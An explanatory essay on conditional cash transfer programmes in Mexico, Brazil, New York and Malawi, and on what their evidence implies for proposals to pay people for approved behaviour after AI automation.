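# Paying people for approved behaviour after automation: what conditional cash transfers predict

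## What are conditional cash transfers, and who proposes paying for approved behaviour after automation?

A conditional cash transfer (CCT) is a regular payment, normally from a government to a poor household, that depends on the household meeting set conditions. Most of the conditions concern children. Parents must enrol them in school, keep their attendance above a set share of school days, and take them for vaccinations and check-ups. Mexico's Progresa and Brazil's Bolsa Escola were among the first CCT programmes. *Rolling Back Progresa* (Marquez-Padilla, Parker and Vogl, 2025) reports that Progresa served as a prototype in more than 60 countries, and that 137 million people in Latin America were receiving CCTs by 2013.

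Some writers want to apply a similar rule if AI systems and robots end up doing most paid work. Many people would then need an income that does not come from wages, and a government could pay it to those who care for relatives, volunteer, study or improve themselves. Such a scheme would pay for approved behaviour, meaning conduct that an institution has listed as earning a payment. No such scheme is operating yet, so the nearest large body of evidence comes from CCTs, where officials have spent almost three decades listing, recording and paying for behaviour.

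### Progresa and Bolsa Família

Mexico's federal government started Progresa in 1997. Later governments renamed it Oportunidades in 2002 and then Prospera. ECLAC's *Young people with Prospera*, an entry in a United Nations database of social programmes, dates the second change to September 2014. Officials surveyed and interviewed households and admitted those with incomes below a minimum welfare line, according to SDG16+'s *Mexico's 20-year conditional cash transfer program supports low-income households to access services*. Families had to enrol their children in school, make sure they attended at least 85 per cent of the time, and go to a clinic for preventive health visits. Teachers recorded attendance, and clinic staff recorded the visits.

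In return the government paid a school grant, which depended on the number of children in school and their grades, and a fixed sum for the clinic visits. The money went to the woman at the head of the household. Marquez-Padilla and colleagues note that the payments added about 30 per cent to the average recipient's income. They therefore made up a little under a quarter of the household's total income, so a family that lost all of them still had its own earnings, which were the larger part.

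From 2002 the programme also offered money for school supplies, support for households with members over 70 and help with energy costs, according to Harvard Ministerial Leadership Program's *From Progresa to Prospera*. A separate component gave teenagers points for each school year they passed, and those who finished high school before the age of 22 received 4,890 pesos in a savings account. This payment depended on completing school, whereas the regular grants depended on attendance.

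On 25 February 2019, less than three months after President Andrés Manuel López Obrador took office, the government announced in its official gazette that it would replace Prospera, which then supported 7 million households, with an education grant called Becas Benito Juárez. The new grant paid a flat 800 pesos a month to each family with at least one child in ninth grade or below, and 800 pesos directly to each high-school student. The government dropped the 85 per cent rule, stopped monitoring attendance and did not replace the health payments. Total spending stayed about the same, but benefits in the poorest quarter of localities fell by 65 per cent.

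Brazil's programme has lasted longer. The federal government launched Bolsa Família in 2003 as the successor to Bolsa Escola. *The Political Economy of Program Enforcement* (Brollo, Kaufmann and La Ferrara, 2017) describes its rules in 2008 and 2009. A family registered with its municipality and declared its income, and the Ministry of Social Development then decided whether it qualified. Families with a monthly income below 58 reais a person, about 30 US dollars, could receive 62 reais a month. Families below 120 reais a person could receive a further 18 reais (20 from mid-2008) for each of up to three children in school. For a poor family with three schoolchildren, the stipend came to 40 per cent of total income.

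Every school-aged child in the family had to attend at least 85 per cent of school days each month. Parents also had to keep vaccinations and health checks up to date for children under seven, and pregnant and nursing women had to go to regular check-ups. The attendance record passed through many hands on its way to the ministry that paid:

1. The Ministry of Social Development drew up the list of children to monitor, and the Ministry of Education made it available to every municipality.
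2. A "conditionality manager" in the municipal administration sent each school the names of its own pupils.
3. Teachers marked attendance every day. The school's director added up the figures and could excuse an absence, so that it no longer counted against the family.
4. Every two or three months the figures went back up to the Ministry of Education, which reported them to the Ministry of Social Development.

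Officials checked the health conditions much more loosely, and only every six months. A family whose attendance record fell short faced a sanction, which in these programmes means a warning or the delay, suspension or cancellation of payment. The government's bulletin *Informe Bolsa Família nº 108* (2026) still lists similar steps.

Jair Bolsonaro's government replaced Bolsa Família with Auxílio Brasil in late 2021. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who had founded the original in his first term as president, relaunched it under the old name in 2023. A Gazeta do Acre's *Confira o calendário de pagamento do Bolsa Família em novembro* (2024) lists the rules after the relaunch. A family qualifies if its monthly income is no more than 218 reais a person. It receives at least 600 reais, plus 150 for each child up to the age of six and 50 for each child or adolescent from 7 to 18. Families with pregnant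 or nursing women can also get the 50-real supplement.

In June 2026 the programme paid 13.84 billion reais to 19.34 million families, with an average payment of 677.66 reais, according to *LIVE Diálogos Bolsa Família* (2026), a briefing by the Secretaria Nacional de Renda de Cidadania, the department that runs it. Those families contained 50.1 million people, close to a quarter of all Brazilians. According to the same briefing, a family whose income rises above the entry limit but stays under 706 reais a person keeps half the benefit for a limited period, which the government was then extending from 12 to 18 months for one group of families. A family can therefore lose its payment either by failing the conditions or by no longer being poor.

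Both governments have paid according to what a register contains, and researchers have terms for how this can differ from the programme's purpose. Compliance means meeting the condition as the programme records it. Attendance is a proxy, a measurable behaviour that stands in for the goals of learning and, later, a better-paid adult life. Gaming means raising the recorded proxy, or qualifying for payment, in ways that do not serve the goal, as when a teacher helps a family by marking an absent child present. Administrative discretion is the freedom of officials to interpret, add to, record or waive conditions, as when a Brazilian school director decides that an absence had a good reason. A shadow condition is a task that local officials demand of recipients although the rules do not contain it, such as cleaning the clinic. Crowding out is the effect by which a payment can weaken a person's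 own reasons for doing something, so that a mother who once sent her daughter to school out of conviction comes to do it for the money.

### Why attach a condition at all?

An unconditional cash transfer (UCT) gives the same families the same money and requires nothing in return. It should work just as well as a conditional transfer against one common cause of poor schooling, a shortage of money. Parents may want to keep a fifteen-year-old in school but need the wage the child could earn, and no bank will lend them money against a teenager's future earnings. Either kind of transfer helps the family manage without that wage.

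The case for a condition starts from families that could manage without a child's wage but still choose work for the child. Suppose parents value another year of school at *B* and the child could earn *W* by working instead. They choose school if *B* is greater than *W*. A UCT of size *T* arrives whatever they decide, so they compare *B* + *T* with *W* + *T* and decide as before, unless the extra money changes how badly they need the wage. A CCT arrives only if the child attends school, so they compare *B* + *T* with *W*. If *B* is 80 pesos, *W* is 100 and *T* is 30, the child goes to work under the UCT (110 against 130) and to school under the CCT (110 against 100). The condition acts as a subsidy that lowers the price of schooling relative to the family's other options.

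Lowering that price makes sense only if families would otherwise buy too little schooling, and economists give two main reasons to think they would. The first is that people may have present bias, a tendency to give too much weight to what they lose today compared with what they gain later. The second is incomplete parental altruism, which means that parents care somewhat less about the child's future than the child eventually will. These parents will invest too little in schooling because they give up the child's wage now, while the child gets the benefit as an adult.

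Marquez-Padilla and colleagues find that Mexican boys on the margin of dropping out see a substantial wage advantage from finishing high school only in their early forties, when graduates earn over 25 per cent more than dropouts. Before that age, a construction job without a high-school degree pays as well as any other option. The comparison is descriptive, and boys who finish school may differ from those who leave in other ways that affect their pay. Still, a father looking ten years ahead would correctly see no financial gain from the extra years of school.

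The other reason for conditions is political. Taxpayers may accept a transfer more readily if recipients do something in return. Brollo and colleagues point out that enforcement can win or lose votes, since taxpayers and families who comply may reward a government for being strict while families who lose money may punish it. They add that politicians may respond by relaxing enforcement in election years, which can leave a programme conditional in name only. Present bias and imperfect altruism justify a condition only if it changes what families do, but a condition that changed nothing could still satisfy taxpayers as long as they believed in it.

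A labelled cash transfer falls between a CCT and a UCT. It is described as being for a purpose, such as schooling, but has no check or penalty. Actual programmes do not always fit one category. Becas Benito Juárez formally required enrolment, but it came close to being a labelled transfer once the government stopped monitoring attendance.

### Proposals for income after automation

The oldest of the proposals, Anthony Atkinson's *The Case for a Participation Income* (1996), was not a response to automation. Atkinson, a British economist, wanted fewer people to depend on means-tested benefits, which shrink or stop as a person's other income rises. He favoured a citizen's income, now more often called a universal basic income (UBI), which is a regular payment to every individual with no behaviour required. But he doubted that it could win political support while it stayed unconditional, at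 a time when governments in Britain and elsewhere worried about welfare dependency. He therefore proposed a participation income, a basic income paid to everyone who contributes to society in an approved way, alongside improved social insurance and, if governments wished, a minimum wage.

*The Public Administration Case against Participation Income* (De Wispelaere and Stirton, 2007) quotes Atkinson's list of the contributions that would qualify someone for a participation income. The list covers employees, the self-employed, people off work through sickness or injury, people whom a disability prevents from working, and unemployed people who are available for work. It also includes approved education or training, care for young, elderly or disabled dependants, and approved forms of voluntary work. Eligibility would depend only on behaviour, regardless of income, wealth or living arrangements,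 whereas Progresa admitted families because they were poor and then required certain behaviour for them to stay.

De Wispelaere and Stirton distinguish between people's reasons for supporting the proposal. Atkinson would have preferred an unconditional payment but accepted a condition as a way to get a payment through parliament. Others, such as the political theorist Stuart White, think the condition is right in itself, because people who share in what society produces owe something in return. De Wispelaere and Stirton reject the proposal because they think officials could not enforce such a broad condition without placing heavy burdens on themselves and on claimants.

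Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who was founding president of Google China, applied the idea to automation. In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers* he predicted that within 15 years AI would be technically able to replace 40 to 50 per cent of jobs in the United States. His remedy, as quoted in SF Magazine, was a "social investment stipend", a decent salary that the government would pay to people who spend their time on activities that make society kinder and more creative. He named care work, community service and education as its three pillars, but said less about who would judge whether an activity qualified.

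In *What Silicon Valley gets wrong about universal basic income*, Lee opposes simply handing out cash. He argues that most displaced workers cannot foresee which occupations will survive, so they would spend their basic income retraining for jobs that machines will take next. This claim about adults' poor foresight resembles the argument that poor families underinvest in their children. Lee's first priority is nonetheless to guarantee everyone food, shelter and basic health care. Paid volunteering is fourth on his list of five, and he says only that governments should consider it for retired and displaced workers.

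Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, raises a more speculative version in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He asks how people will support themselves once AI is so capable and cheap that human labour no longer earns a living. AI systems might give out resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", a judgement ultimately derived from human values. The AI systems would then decide which activities to reward, whereas Lee's stipend leaves that decision to a government. Amodei lists this among several possibilities, including a large UBI, which he suspects would be only a small part of a solution. He says that all of them have many possible problems and that exploitative or dystopian outcomes are possible.

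The most detailed list of paid behaviour appears in a post on an online forum about AI. The writer assumes that AI systems and robots can do practically all human jobs, that a UBI covers everyone's basic needs, and that some things remain scarce, such as antiques, large natural diamonds and holiday retreats in the best locations. On top of the UBI people could earn a "conditional supplemental income" in credits, which companies, governments or AI systems would offer for activities that raise a person's well-being:

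- taking courses in personal development, emotional intelligence or mental health
- becoming less prone to anger and taking more responsibility for one's emotions
- overcoming fears
- spending time with other people without drugs or alcohol
- taking on challenges that build character, including fitness goals and fasting
- learning farming, survival skills and other forms of self-reliance
- showing skill or excellence in something, for instance art, sport or mathematics

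Attendance at a course can be recorded, as it was in Mexican schools, but it is much harder to say what a record of anger or fear would look like. The writer also predicts that people who begin for the credits will find they need possessions less and value the work for itself more, which is the opposite of crowding out. The post gives no evidence for this.

Only part of the economic case for CCTs applies to these proposals. The argument from imperfect altruism depends on one person deciding for another, as a parent does for a child, but the new schemes would pay adults for what they do themselves. The argument from present bias, which the forum writer's scheme depends on most, still applies, as does the political argument that persuaded Atkinson. Lee adds that care and community service are valuable to other people and that markets pay too little for them. If he is right, the payment is closer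 to a wage than to a subsidy for self-improvement.

The proposals also differ in how much a person could lose. An income floor is the income a person keeps however they behave. The forum writer sets the floor at a full UBI and attaches conditions only to luxuries, and Lee wants to guarantee subsistence before anything else. Atkinson's participation income has no unconditional layer, so someone who did nothing on the list would have to rely on other benefits, savings or family. Even people who like the idea can disagree about how high the floor should be. One reader of the forum post replied that people's income should come from the UBI, full stop, but then suggested that if bad psychology became a major threat to a rich society, it might make sense to withhold a large part of the proceeds of AI to give people a reason to look after their minds.

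Paying people for approved behaviour is a minority idea, and the best-known proposals of 2026 are for unconditional income or ownership. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) starts with measures to keep people in work and turns to UBI or universal capital accounts if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, no longer thinks fixed cash payments are enough and wants citizens to hold a stake in what AI produces, according to a round-up by the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN). In April OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026). Elon Musk calls for "universal high income" through federal cheques (quoted in Rajan, *On UBI, UBW, and UEW*, 2026), and in October he promised every child in the United States a share in his company SpaceX. Trammell and Ho's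 *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026) sorts the main options into cash, free public services, personal capital and state-owned funds, and finds that the debate is mostly about how much control citizens should have over the capital. Some versions would stop people from selling their assets or borrowing against future payments, but none of the main options makes people earn the money by good conduct.

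## Do people do what they are paid to do?

Proposals to pay for approved behaviour assume that people will do more of something if they are paid for it. Mexico's government tested this unusually well when it introduced Progresa, because it chose at random which villages would get the money first.

### Progresa's village experiment

In October 1997 the government surveyed every household in 495 poor rural villages and classed about two-thirds of the households as poor enough to qualify. It picked 314 of the villages at random to start receiving grants in the summer of 1998 and made the other 181 wait until the autumn of 2000, so those villages served as a control group for two years. In *School subsidies for the poor*, Schultz (2004) compared poor children in the two sets of villages, using two household surveys from before the grants began and three from after.

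The grants ran from third grade to ninth and rose with the grade. Mothers received 70 pesos a month for a child in third grade and 135 for one in sixth, the last year of primary school. In the three years of junior secondary school they received 200 to 225 pesos for a boy and 210 to 255 for a girl. Girls' grants were higher because girls in these villages were less likely than boys to continue past primary school. The top grant was 44 per cent of a male day-labourer's monthly wage and about two-thirds of what a child of that age could earn by working full time, so families who kept a teenager in school still gave up some money.

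Before the programme, about 96 per cent of children who had finished between one and five years of primary school were still enrolled, compared with 58 per cent of those who had finished sixth grade. Only about a quarter of the villages had a junior secondary school, so for many children the next grade meant a daily journey as well as a lost wage. Among those who had finished the first year of secondary school, enrolment was back above 95 per cent. Most of the dropping out before ninth grade therefore happened between primary and secondary school, and a payment could change little at other grades.

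Schultz estimates that Progresa's grants made children who had finished sixth grade 8.7 percentage points more likely to be in school, with gains of 10.0 points for girls and 8.5 for boys. These are difference-in-differences estimates, which subtract the gap between Progresa and control villages before the grants from the gap afterwards. The gap after the grants began was 11.1 points overall, 14.8 for girls and 6.5 for boys. It exaggerates the difference between the sexes because, before the grants, girls in the Progresa villages were already 4.8 points ahead of girls in the control villages, while boys were 1.9 points behind.

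In primary school, controlling for family and village, Schultz estimated a gain of 0.9 percentage points for girls and 0.8 for boys, from a starting level of 94 per cent. The gains in the later years of junior secondary school were also small, and Schultz could not distinguish most of them from chance.

Schultz then added up the effects grade by grade and estimated that, if the early effects lasted, the programme would add about two-thirds of a year of schooling over a whole childhood. Children could otherwise expect about 6.8 years out of a possible nine. Much of the gain came from preventing a decline in schooling. Farming conditions worsened between 1997 and 1999, and expected schooling fell from 6.66 years to 6.14 in the control villages but rose slightly in the Progresa villages, from 6.80 to 6.95.

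Schultz could match only 19,716 of the 40,959 children in the first survey across all five rounds, mainly because some interviewers recorded identification codes wrongly. In a larger sample that did not need matching, the gains in secondary school were 7.1 points for girls and 5.2 for boys, compared with 9.2 and 6.2 in the matched sample. The gains came almost entirely from enrolment. Among children who were already enrolled, the programme explained little of the difference in how often they went to class, although the government was paying for regular attendance.

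### The cost of paying people who would comply anyway

Suppose 100 children qualify for a school attendance grant. Seventy would go to school without it, and the grant raises the number to 78. The government cannot tell the 70 from the other eight, so it pays all 78, which is 9.75 payments for each child who attends because of the grant. If *p* is the share who would comply without the money and *q* the share who comply with it, the government makes *q* / (*q* − *p*) payments for each person whose behaviour changes.

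By this formula, when most people already comply unpaid, even the most effective grant makes many payments for each change in behaviour. If 94 per cent comply unpaid, a grant that got every remaining child to comply would make 100 / 6, or nearly 17, payments for each change. If only 20 per cent comply unpaid and the grant adds the same eight points as in the first example, it makes 28 / 8, or 3.5, payments for each change.

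The same formula applies to Progresa's own figures. At the start of secondary school, enrolment of 58 per cent and a gain of 8.7 points give about 7.7 payments for each extra child in school. With grants of 200 to 210 pesos, that is nearly 1,600 pesos a month, close to three times what a day-labourer earned. In primary school, enrolment of 94 per cent and a gain of just under one point give about 110 payments for each extra child. Schultz's direct comparison of villages, without the controls, shows larger gains of 2 to 5 points in the primary grades that carried a grant, which would lower the number to roughly 20 to 50. Even then, an extra primary pupil cost more than an extra secondary pupil, although the primary grants were smaller.

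The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), which evaluated Progresa for the government from 1998 to 2000, concluded that the programme could raise enrolment more by concentrating on secondary school. According to *Experimental Design for Policy Choice* (2026), which reuses the Progresa data to study how governments should design such trials, officials saw the results and then offered exactly the same subsidy in more villages.

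Paying mothers whose children would have gone to school anyway was defensible, because Progresa was also Mexico's main way of getting money to poor families, and the grant relieved these mothers' poverty as much as anyone else's. Payments to people who would comply anyway are a waste only to the extent that the aim is to change behaviour. Atkinson's participation income would also go mostly to people for things they already do, such as working or looking after a parent. It would look extremely expensive as an incentive, so its supporters would have to defend it mainly as an income.

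### What Bolsa Família's penalties taught families

A payment can only work as an incentive if people believe that they will lose it when they fail the condition. In Brazil, families had good reason to doubt this at first. The government barely enforced Bolsa Família's attendance rule in the early years and tightened up only from 2007. Penalties then rose in five stages:

1. At the first recorded failure, the family received a warning and kept its money.
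2. At the second, the government blocked the payment for 30 days and then paid the arrears in full.
3. At the third, the family lost 60 days of payments for good.
4. At the fourth, it lost another 60 days.
5. At the fifth, the government cancelled the benefit. The family could apply again after 18 months.

A family that complied for 18 months in a row went back to the start of the series of penalties. Unlike in Progresa, one child's absences put the whole family's payment at risk, including the part for brothers and sisters who had attended every day. When families went to collect their money, they received a message with the child's name, the month of the failure and the possible next penalty. It arrived two to six months after the absences because the attendance records had to pass through so many offices.

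Brollo, Kaufmann and La Ferrara show in a companion paper that children attend school more after their own family is penalised. In *Learning Spillovers in Conditional Welfare Programs* (2018), they study whether families also react to penalties on other people, following 478,511 recipient households in Brazil's poor Northeast through 2008 and 2009. By then the government was acting on about 92 per cent of recorded failures to comply, and a child fell below the required 85 per cent attendance in about one month out of twenty.

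This is hard to establish, because classmates' attendance can rise and fall together for other reasons. A harvest might keep half a class away in May, and the same children might happen to return in August just as the warnings arrive. To address this, Brollo and colleagues check whether attendance improves shortly before classmates receive their warnings, which it should not do if the warnings are the cause. They also look at the classmates of a child's brothers and sisters, who may be in a different school and so not share the child's teacher or friends.

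Their neatest comparison uses the dates on which families collect their money at the bank. The last digit of an identification number determines which of ten dates each family is given, so which neighbours are there on the same day is close to random. If some of those neighbours receive penalties that day, the family may well hear about it.

In all of these comparisons, children attended more after other families received penalties. When the share of warned classmates rose by one standard deviation (a typical variation between classes and months), a child's chance of failing the condition fell by 1.2 per cent the next month and 2.4 per cent the month after. For neighbours at the same collection point, the falls were 1.5 and 3 per cent. These are percentages of an already low rate. A fall of 2.4 per cent reduces failures from 5.1 to just under 5.0 per hundred monthly records, so the effect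 of any single wave of warnings is slight. But it comes at no extra cost and adds to any effect the penalties have on the families that receive them.

Families responded more when somebody they knew received a penalty at a higher stage than they had reached themselves. A family whose own payment has been blocked already knows that the government will block payments, but it may not believe that the government will cancel them until that happens to somebody it knows. Brollo and colleagues interpret this as learning, and they suggest that governments could publish how many local families have received penalties. Families presumably also learn that penalties are less likely when officials stop enforcing the conditions, whether from neglect or because an election is near.

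### Twenty-two rewards in New York

Progresa and Bolsa Família paid for a few behaviours in places where poor families had little other help. New York City's Family Rewards pilot was closer to the long lists of paid behaviours that writers on automation have in mind. The privately funded pilot ran from 2007 to 2010 in six of the city's poorest neighbourhoods and offered 22 separate payments for children's education, preventive health care and parents' work. A parent could earn 20 dollars a month for keeping up public health insurance, and a family earned 600 dollars when a high-school student passed one of the state's subject exams. The pilot also paid for getting a library card, attending 95 per cent of school days, discussing test results with a teacher and holding a full-time job.

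The research organisation MDRC took about 4,800 families who had applied, with 11,000 children, and gave half of them access to the rewards by a kind of lottery. In the final results, Riccio and Miller (2016), in *New York City's First Conditional Cash Transfer Program*, report that nearly every family in the programme earned something and that the average was over 8,700 dollars in three years. In the third year the payments raised household income by about 22 per cent. As a way of getting money to poor people on verifiable conditions, the scheme worked. Its effects on the behaviour were patchier:

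| Behaviour or result that earned a reward | Effect compared with families outside the programme |
|---|---|
| Dental check-ups | Parents were about 12 points more likely to have had two or more in a year |
| Medical check-ups | No increase; most families already had them |
| High-school results of ninth-graders who already read well | 82 per cent graduated within six years, nearly 10 points more |
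| High-school results of weaker ninth-graders | No gain |
| Attendance and test results in elementary and middle school | No pattern of gains |
| Full-time work | Parents reported more of it, but official records show no rise in employment |

As with primary schooling in Mexico, the payments for medical check-ups rewarded something nearly all families already did. The city's planners had underestimated how many poor families already had health insurance and a regular doctor. Dental care was less common and rose a good deal. *Conditional Cash Transfers And Health Of Low-Income Families In The US*, by Courtin, Muennig and colleagues, analyses the same trial and also reports a large increase in preventive dental care and only a modest one in insurance coverage.

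The weaker ninth-graders do not fit this explanation. They made up about two-thirds of their year and had the most room to improve, yet the money had no measurable effect on their schooling. Riccio and Miller think these students may have been too poorly prepared, or too disengaged from school, for the rewards to matter. A family with insurance can get to the dentist if it decides to, but a fourteen-year-old who is several years behind in reading cannot pass a state exam just by deciding to. Payment therefore seems to work only when the behaviour is uncommon and people can do it once they want to. If so, paying people to take a course in emotional intelligence is much more likely to work than paying them to become less prone to anger.

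The programme also rewarded parents for working, with mixed results. In a survey, about 56 per cent of parents in the programme had a job, compared with 50 per cent of the control group, but the state's unemployment insurance records, which miss some jobs such as private child care, show no overall change. According to those records, parents without a high-school qualification worked slightly less than similar parents outside the programme. They also earned 2,934 dollars less, a drop of almost 8 per cent. Riccio and Miller suggest that these parents earned what they could from the health and education rewards and looked less hard for a job. If that is right, rewarding many activities lets people collect their income from the ones they find easiest, and they may do less of the harder ones.

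The successes also call for some caution. Riccio and Miller tested many outcomes and subgroups, and they count a result as statistically significant if chance alone would produce it less than one time in ten, so a few of their findings are likely to be flukes. The gain in graduation comes from the 31 per cent of ninth-graders who already read at the expected level.

MDRC and the city tried again from 2011 to 2014 with Family Rewards 2.0. Miller, Miller and colleagues evaluated it in the Bronx and in Memphis, Tennessee, in *Effects of a Modified Conditional Cash Transfer Program in Two American Cities*. In response to the first trial, the designers cut the number of rewards from 22 to eight, admitted only families with a child in ninth or tenth grade, paid every month instead of every two, and gave each family an adviser. The evidence-review site Straight Talk on Evidence considers the trial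 well run but calls the effects on the targeted outcomes "largely disappointing".

### Pé-de-Meia and the Brazilian drop-out rate

Brazil has since directed payments at the years when poor students leave school, as the Mexican results suggest it should. Pé-de-Meia, whose name means "nest egg", began in 2024 and pays students from poor families in public upper-secondary schools. Todos Pela Educação (2024), a Brazilian education organisation, describes the rules. Students who attend at least 80 per cent of the time receive regular payments into an account in their own name, which they can spend as they like. For each school year they pass, the government adds 1,000 reais to a savings account that they cannot touch until they finish upper-secondary school. The programme also makes a single payment of 200 reais linked to the Enem, the national exam that universities use for admissions. Coimbra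 (2026) reports in *Pé-de-Meia* that the programme had reached more than 7 million young people by November 2026.

Official figures show a large fall in drop-out, but its size depends on the starting year, and the programme did not exist in 2022 or 2023. The education ministry's fact sheet, MEC's *Pé-de-Meia e Ensino Médio* (2026), puts the drop-out rate in public upper-secondary schools at 6.4 per cent in 2022 and 3.6 per cent in 2024. By 2025 drop-out was 61 per cent lower than in 2022, according to NovoEste's *Censo Escolar* (2026), and 34 per cent lower than in 2023, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Abandono no ensino médio cai 34% após Pé-de-Meia* (2026).

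If those two percentages cover the same schools, the yearly rates work out at about 3.8 per cent in 2023, 3.6 in 2024 and 2.5 in 2025. The biggest fall, of more than two and a half points, came before the government had paid any student. The rate barely changed in the first year of payments and fell by about one point in the second. Pé-de-Meia may well have caused some of that later drop, but the ministry credits a combination of policies, including longer school days and better internet connections, and there is no control group to separate their effects.

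Exam registrations are more persuasive evidence. In 2023, students whose families received Bolsa Família were the least likely of any public-school group to register for the Enem, and 56.2 per cent did so. The share rose to 66.4 per cent in 2024 and 75.1 per cent in 2025, according to a Brazilian government flyer, and these students are now the most likely to register. A general improvement in schools would not obviously explain why the poorest group overtook all the others. Registering for an exam is also easy for anyone who wants to, much like booking a dental check-up.

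The best available estimate of the effect on drop-out is a forecast. A team led by the economist Ricardo Paes de Barros at the São Paulo university Insper (2026) simulated the programme using a model of how young people choose between school and work. About 23 per cent of those who start upper-secondary school leave before finishing, and the team predicts that Pé-de-Meia lowers this by 6.3 percentage points. Of every four students who would have left without the programme, one would finish, one would leave later and two would leave just as they would have done. By the earlier formula, the government supports about 13 students to graduation for each one who would otherwise have dropped out. The team still expects the benefits to society to exceed the cost.

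In the model, larger payments keep more students in school, but each additional real has less effect than the one before. Shifting more of the money to the final year should increase the effect without increasing the total paid. The payment has less effect where students cannot combine school with a job, since they give up more income by staying. Adding the federal scholarship has little effect where a state already runs a similar one.

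Researchers have not yet compared these predictions with what students did. When Insper launched the work in March 2026, the economist Cecília Machado asked for open data on budgets and recipients so that somebody could make the comparison. In July the education ministry had still not published how many students dropped out of Pé-de-Meia in 2024 and 2025, according to Boa Informação's *MEC não divulga número de alunos que abandonaram o Pé-de-Meia em 2024* (2026).

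## What does the condition add to the money?

Progresa gave families both more money and a reason to send their children to school. Schultz compared families who had both with families who had neither, so the estimates do not separate the effect of the condition from the effect of being less poor. Separating them takes three groups: one that receives money with a condition, one that receives the same money without it, and one that receives nothing.

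### Two kinds of payment in Malawi

Baird, McIntosh and Özler (2011) ran the first experiment of this kind, reported in *Cash or Condition?*, in the Zomba district of southern Malawi. Only about a quarter of Malawian children of secondary-school age were then in secondary school. The experiment covered 2,284 girls in 161 census areas, all aged 13 to 22, unmarried and in school when it began. The researchers randomly assigned 46 areas to a CCT, 27 to a UCT and 88 to no transfer, so 506 girls could receive the conditional payment, 283 the unconditional one and 1,495 neither.

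The payments ran through the 2008 and 2009 school years. Parents received between 4 and 10 dollars a month, depending on where they lived, and each girl drew her own payment of 1 to 5 dollars in a public lottery. The average family got about 10 dollars a month, nearly 10 per cent of a Malawian household's spending.

In the CCT areas, staff checked each girl's attendance every month. If she had attended fewer than 80 per cent of school days, they withheld the next month's payment. They never removed a girl from the programme, and payments resumed once her attendance recovered. This was milder than Bolsa Família's series of penalties, which could end in cancellation. In the UCT areas nobody checked attendance, and recipients only had to turn up to collect the money. The programme also paid secondary-school fees for CCT girls, so staff added the average fee to the payments of UCT families and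 called it a bonus, without mentioning fees.

The UCT girls understood these rules. Of the 15 interviewed afterwards, only one had feared losing money for missing school. But many had friends in the CCT areas and knew that staff tracked those girls' attendance, and they thought the whole programme was about education. The Malawian UCT was therefore partly a labelled transfer, and money with no message attached might have raised schooling less. Baird and colleagues also mention the opposite possibility, that seeing the CCT nearby discouraged the UCT girls. One UCT girl told an interviewer that the managers cared only about the conditional group.

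### What the girls reported and what their teachers reported

The researchers asked the girls whether they had been in school in each term. They then visited the schools that the girls had named and put the same question to their teachers. The two sets of answers point in opposite directions on schooling:

| Outcome after two years | Girls with no payment | Change with the CCT | Change with the UCT |
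|---|---|---|---|
| Terms in school out of six, according to the girls | 5.19 | +0.23 | +0.41 |
| Terms in school out of six, according to their teachers | 4.79 | +0.54 | +0.23 |
| Ever married | 18.0% | −1.2 points (could be chance) | −7.9 points |
| Ever pregnant | 24.7% | +2.9 points (could be chance) | −6.7 points |

According to the girls' own reports, the money raised enrolment more without the condition, but their teachers' reports showed the unconditional transfer raising enrolment only 43 per cent as much as the conditional one.

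Baird and colleagues used the schools' attendance registers to check what girls and teachers had reported. Among girls without payments who said they were in school in the second term of 2009, 17 per cent had not attended a single day. Girls in the areas with unconditional transfers exaggerated just as often. In the areas with conditional transfers the figure was 9.3 percentage points lower, presumably because those girls knew they were being checked. Teachers overstated enrolment much less, and to about the same extent in every group. A survey of the girls alone would therefore have made conditional transfers look less effective than they were.

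The researchers found legible attendance registers for only 384 of the 821 girls they looked for. Among those 384, girls with a CCT attended about ten more days in 2009 than girls without payments, while any gain from the UCT was too small to distinguish from chance. The condition made the most difference in the first term of the year, when food is scarcest and malaria peaks. The CCT girls also did slightly better on an English test taken at home, where teachers could not help them.

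To replicate the study, Reimão (2019), in *Cash and change*, ran the original team's code on its cleaned data and got nearly identical results, including those based on the teachers' reports. Reimão then rebuilt the analysis from the raw household surveys and again found that the girls' own answers favour the UCT. The raw school data were not public, and the original team did not provide them after several requests, so nobody outside the team has rebuilt the evidence that favours the CCT. Reimão suggests checking whether particular teachers or schools overstated the attendance of CCT girls, who stood to lose money if they were absent. Baird and colleagues had the same worry, so in the first year they sent staff to a random sample of schools to call the roll after the teacher had done so. The register matched in all but one school. Because the registers and the test scores both agree with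 the teachers' reports, those reports are more credible than the girls' own answers.

The smallest conditional transfer, 5 dollars a month for parent and girl together, raised enrolment as much as larger ones did. With unconditional transfers, each extra dollar a month for the parents added 0.081 of a term of enrolment, and parents would have needed more than 10 dollars a month to match the effect of the 5-dollar conditional transfer. By contrast, Insper's model of Pé-de-Meia predicts that larger conditional payments keep more students in school. The difference may be that Brazilian teenagers give up much more in wages by staying.

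### The girls who left school

Schoolgirls in Zomba are rarely married. In early 2010, just after the last payment, 1.1 per cent of the girls still in school had married. Among girls who had left school, about half had married both in the areas with conditional transfers and in the areas without payments. In the areas with unconditional transfers, roughly half that share had married.

The CCT could therefore delay marriage only by keeping girls in school. By early 2010 it had kept an extra 5.8 girls in every 100 in school. Girls who left were about 50 percentage points more likely to marry, so this should have prevented about three marriages per 100 girls. Baird and colleagues estimate 2.6, too few to distinguish from chance in a study of this size. Under the UCT about 40 girls in 100 left school, but they kept receiving money and were more than 20 percentage points less likely to be married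 than other girls who had left. That comes to at least eight fewer marriages per 100 girls.

The comparison between girls who had left school is not randomised, because the payments affected who left. But the overall fall in marriages under the UCT does come from the random assignment. A plausible explanation is that parents were marrying off their daughters because they needed money. This fits with the finding that each extra dollar a month parents received without a condition lowered the chance of marriage by 1.7 percentage points.

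Reimão confirms the falls in marriage and pregnancy but gives reasons to doubt that poverty relief explains all of them. The programme had admitted only unmarried girls, so some families may have put off a wedding for fear of losing the payment, although Baird and colleagues found no sign that UCT girls believed marrying would end it. The falls among schoolgirls in UCT areas who were not offered any money are harder to explain, since these girls had no extra income. Where a third of the eligible girls received the UCT, the others were 10.4 percentage points less likely to marry and 9.4 points less likely to become pregnant than girls in areas without payments. Perhaps they followed their friends, or hoped that the programme would expand to include them.

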